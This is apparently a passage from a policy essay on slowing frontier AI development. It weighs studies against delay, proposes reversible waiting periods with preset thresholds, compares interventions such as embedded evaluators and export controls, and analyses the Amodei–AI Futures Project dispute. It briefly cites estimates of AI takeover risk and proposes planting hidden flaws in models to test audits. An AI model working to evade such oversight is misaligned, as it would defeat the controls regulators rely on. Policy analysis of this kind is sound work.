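If the study itself uses up 0.2 points, the government can lose up to 1.88 points through delay before the study stops being worthwhile. The next table shows how long it could wait.

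| Cost of each month's delay, in points | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38 months |
| 0.1 | 19 months |
| 0.2 | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months |
| 1 | 2 months |

A one-year study is worth waiting for if each month of delay loses 0.1 points, but if each month loses 0.2, the government should act at once or find a quicker study. A quick, rough study can be better than a slow, careful one. At 0.1 points a month, and ignoring the cost of the studies, a two-month study that is right 70 percent of the time gains 1.12 points after subtracting the loss from delay, while a one-year study that is right 80 percent of the time gains only 0.88.

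The government may also lose the chance to act while it waits, for example if one developer gets so far ahead that no rule can bind it. With a 2 percent chance of this each month, the expected value of waiting a year for the 80 percent study is 7.68 × 0.98¹², or about 6.0, which is still better than the 5.6 from acting now. With a 3 percent chance, it falls to 5.3, and the government should not wait. People who disagree about whether to wait may therefore agree about the race itself and disagree only about how soon it will be too late to intervene.

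### Acting and learning at the same time

A government can act while it studies a problem. If the benefits of a policy build up evenly over five years and the study takes six months, the government could start with enforcement and switch to assurance if the study supports the change. This approach is worth about 7.5 points, compared with 6.9 for doing nothing until the study ends and 5.6 for enforcing permanently without a study.

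Starting early is the better plan only if switching loses no more than about one point. The first measure should therefore be easy to reverse, such as a waiting period that expires after a year. A penalty that leaves another country hostile for a decade is hard to reverse, even if lawmakers can repeal it quickly.

The best first interventions also produce data. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power to make models more capable, 19 percent to serve customers and only 4 percent for other research, including safety. Such figures would show whether a company moved computing power away from safety work after a rival's release, and a later limit on how companies use computing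 power could rely on the same audited figures.

A trial of assurance could itself be the most informative study. Past conduct is a poor guide to whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, because without assurance they may rush in either. The games differ in what a developer does when it is sure that its rival is holding back. Two companies could both adopt the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying, while inspectors told each whether the other was keeping to it. If one company used its new models early despite knowing that the other was waiting, that would be strong evidence of a prisoner's dilemma. If both waited, the evidence for a coordination game would be weaker, because a company might accept a 14-day wait just to protect its reputation.

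Preparation is also fairly easy to justify on thin evidence. A guest post on the blog Noahpinion breaks the case for pacing into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be seriously risky, and building the option to slow down is a good response. Having that option requires giving up much less than using it would. In a follow-up, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues list policies they think governments would have little cause to regret. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has yet worked out what pacing would mean in practice, and that if nobody does so now, policymakers will later adopt a flawed version.

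Some choices don't depend on the disputed facts. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from research into new capabilities. In the model, taking it from customers and using more of it early lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in a dangerous scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in a milder one. Both results were within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cut capability research. If the model is right, a regulator choosing between those rules gains almost nothing by first finding out which scenario is true.

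### Writing the thresholds down first

Once a measure is in force, its supporters will be tempted to read every result as a reason to keep it, and its opponents will be tempted to read every result as a reason to drop it. Officials can limit this by writing down in advance what would make them tighten, relax or end the measure.

- **Start:** every frontier developer waits 14 days before using a new model for research.
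- **Tighten:** the wait becomes 60 days if inspectors find that AI has at least doubled the pace of research at two companies.
- **Relax:** the wait returns to 14 days if a developer outside the rule comes within two months of the leader.
- **End:** the rule expires after 18 months unless inspectors can name safety work that companies did in the extra time.

Amodei has proposed something broadly similar. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted compulsory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and thought more aggressive rules might be needed if AI became more of a threat. For that to work as a threshold, someone has to define "more of a threat" before people start arguing about whether it has been met.

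A threshold for intervening fails if it is reached too late for officials to act. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises plans to stop a company only when auditors find its safety argument unconvincing. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. If officials need six months to bring a rule into force, and the best models gain 14 to 28 points a year on the Epoch index, the threshold has to be 7 to 14 points below the dangerous level. Allowing another 3.5 points for error in a model's score makes the margin 10.5 to 17.5 points.

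Westover also doubts that anyone yet knows how to argue convincingly that a highly capable model is safe. If so, commercial pressure could lead auditors to approve dangerous work. A threshold based on something auditors can count, such as days or computing power, would be harder to manipulate, although it would track the danger less closely.

Research also needs a stopping rule. In the earlier example, if the first study pointed to a prisoner's dilemma, a second study of the same quality couldn't change the decision. If the first pointed to a coordination game, the second would be worth only about 0.1 points. A team that continues after that is probably doing so out of curiosity, at the public's expense.

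### The evidence each intervention needs

Governments should ask for stronger evidence where a mistake would cost more or last longer.

| Intervention | Evidence needed to start | Evidence that should change or end it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Very little for confidential reports; for publication, evidence that the figures won't reveal a close race | Developers test less after learning that a rival is close |
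| Embedded evaluators | Important facts that outsiders can't see | Evaluators leak secrets, or companies withhold key records |
| Domestic speed limit | AI is greatly speeding up research, haste adds danger, and the lead over foreign rivals can absorb the delay | A foreign rival is about to overtake, or companies don't use the time for safety |
| Verified international pause | Inspectors could find a secret project in time, and both states prefer a joint pause to a race | Proof of cheating, or a reliable way to build the technology safely |
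| Export controls | Powerful AI is likely within a few years, and the controls slow the rival's best developers | The rival makes comparable chips, or grows more hostile without falling far behind |

There is already enough evidence to justify embedded evaluators, because Anthropic had a more precise estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research than the one it published, and outsiders couldn't see it. Banking offers a precedent. Amodei points out that regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own employees.

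A speed limit needs more evidence, but how much depends on its form. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and plans for advanced AI, discusses a rule that would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. It notes that the rule would slow progress most if AI were speeding up research dramatically. People who doubt that AI will do so should therefore expect the rule to slow progress only slightly. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap on computing power for capability research as about as good as this rule or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows companies immediately and the nine-month rule has more effect later.

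The crucial evidence for deciding on an international pause is how quickly inspectors could find a secret project. If a secret project needed a year to overtake everyone else, and inspectors had a 10 percent chance of finding it each month, it would have a 28 percent chance of going undetected that long. Doubling the monthly chance to 20 percent would cut that to 7 percent. A trial in which each side hides a harmless test project for the other to find would give a better estimate of the monthly chance than experts' opinions.

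The case for export controls depends on when transformative AI arrives. The International Center for Law & Economics explains that if it arrives within two or three years, controls could stop China from using advanced AI at scale. If it takes a decade or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry, and American companies will have lost the sales for nothing. Feith (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that China's chips were falling further behind America's, partly because of the controls. Even if so, a widening gap in chips doesn't show whether the controls make the race safer, because a rival that is still close may take more risks to catch up.

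### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

A dispute between Amodei and the AI Futures Project shows how a team can turn a policy disagreement into things to measure. In his November essay, Amodei called for American laws to slow AI development but rejected a pause. The AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), arguing that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China is determined to race regardless, the group argues, the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing.

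Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, compulsory testing and embedded evaluators, and welcomes waiting periods. Governments can adopt these measures without first settling the points on which Lifland and Amodei disagree.

**How much time is needed.** Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) is a scenario describing the deal that the AI Futures Project wants. In it, America and China delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Without the two governments' action, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, so the plan gains ten years.

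Part of this gap may come from different standards, since greatly reducing a risk is easier than making it very small. Amodei also writes of making the risk very small, but gives no number. The AI Futures Project gives an illustrative case for its domestic plan, in which slowing down while staying ahead of China cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent. A team should ask both sides what level of risk they would accept, because the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree on how long to wait.

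**How much time each measure gains.** The AI Futures Project has estimated this for several proposals.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
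| A 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 15 percent cap on computing power for capability research | About a year before AI begins to improve itself explosively |

These are rough median estimates from the group's modelling, and Lifland stresses that those for waiting periods are highly uncertain. If they are about right, the wait that Amodei proposes would produce less than half of the minimum delay he says is needed. His plan would let a regulator lengthen the wait substantially, and it could reach his target only if the regulator did so or other limits added to the delay. A team can test the model's predictions within months by recording what researchers at a company with a waiting period can't do while they wait.

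CAISI's tests put a leading Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier. If America paused completely and China continued at its present speed, China would catch up in eight months. But Chinese developers learn from American models, so an American pause would slow them too. At half their present speed they would need 16 months, and at a quarter, 32.

To gain one year from an eight-month lead, America would need China to slow to about two-thirds of its present speed. To gain two years, China would have to slow to a third, and to gain ten years, to about a fifteenth. Amodei's target is just about possible without China's agreement. A ten-year delay isn't, even if the lead doubled. How many years of safety work are needed is the most valuable thing to find out and the hardest to measure. Auditors could plant hidden flaws in models and record how many the companies find. If the share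 found rose quickly each year, that would support Amodei's estimate, and if it barely moved, it would support Lifland's.

Months may not be the right measure of a lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more research, the speed of progress depends increasingly on computing power, so America could slow down now and still move faster later. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when America can't. If five American companies shared America's computing power equally and China put all of its own into one project, each company would have only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project. Whether the five could legally combine their resources would then matter more than a few months' lead.

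Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib proposes that America be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to pressure China into a deal that binds both countries. *AI 2040* instead proposes giving rivals the chance to catch up. Both proposals imply that a treaty that only freezes the American lead would probably fail. Negotiators could easily test this by privately offering China several draft terms, some that fix the two countries' ranking and some that don't, and recording which ones it will discuss.

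### American and British plans

At the end of 2026 the United States relied mainly on voluntary measures. The companies that signed the White House Accord had until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. States had led on legislation, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. Amodei wants a federal law that leaves existing liability for harm intact. He also supports three bills to tighten chip controls, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

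Britain's approach was voluntary too when Casper and colleagues surveyed it in February 2025, although draft legislation seemed only months away. In December 2026, Britain still had no dedicated AI law, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come before such a law. Amodei prefers that domestic rules come first and lead to international ones.

The standards due in January could settle some of the disputed facts at little extra cost if they require auditors to record when staff first use each new model, how each company divides its computing power and which planned tests it drops. Governments would then have a year of comparable records by early 2028. With standards that require only a statement that controls exist, governments will have to make the same decisions in early 2028 with little more evidence than they have now.
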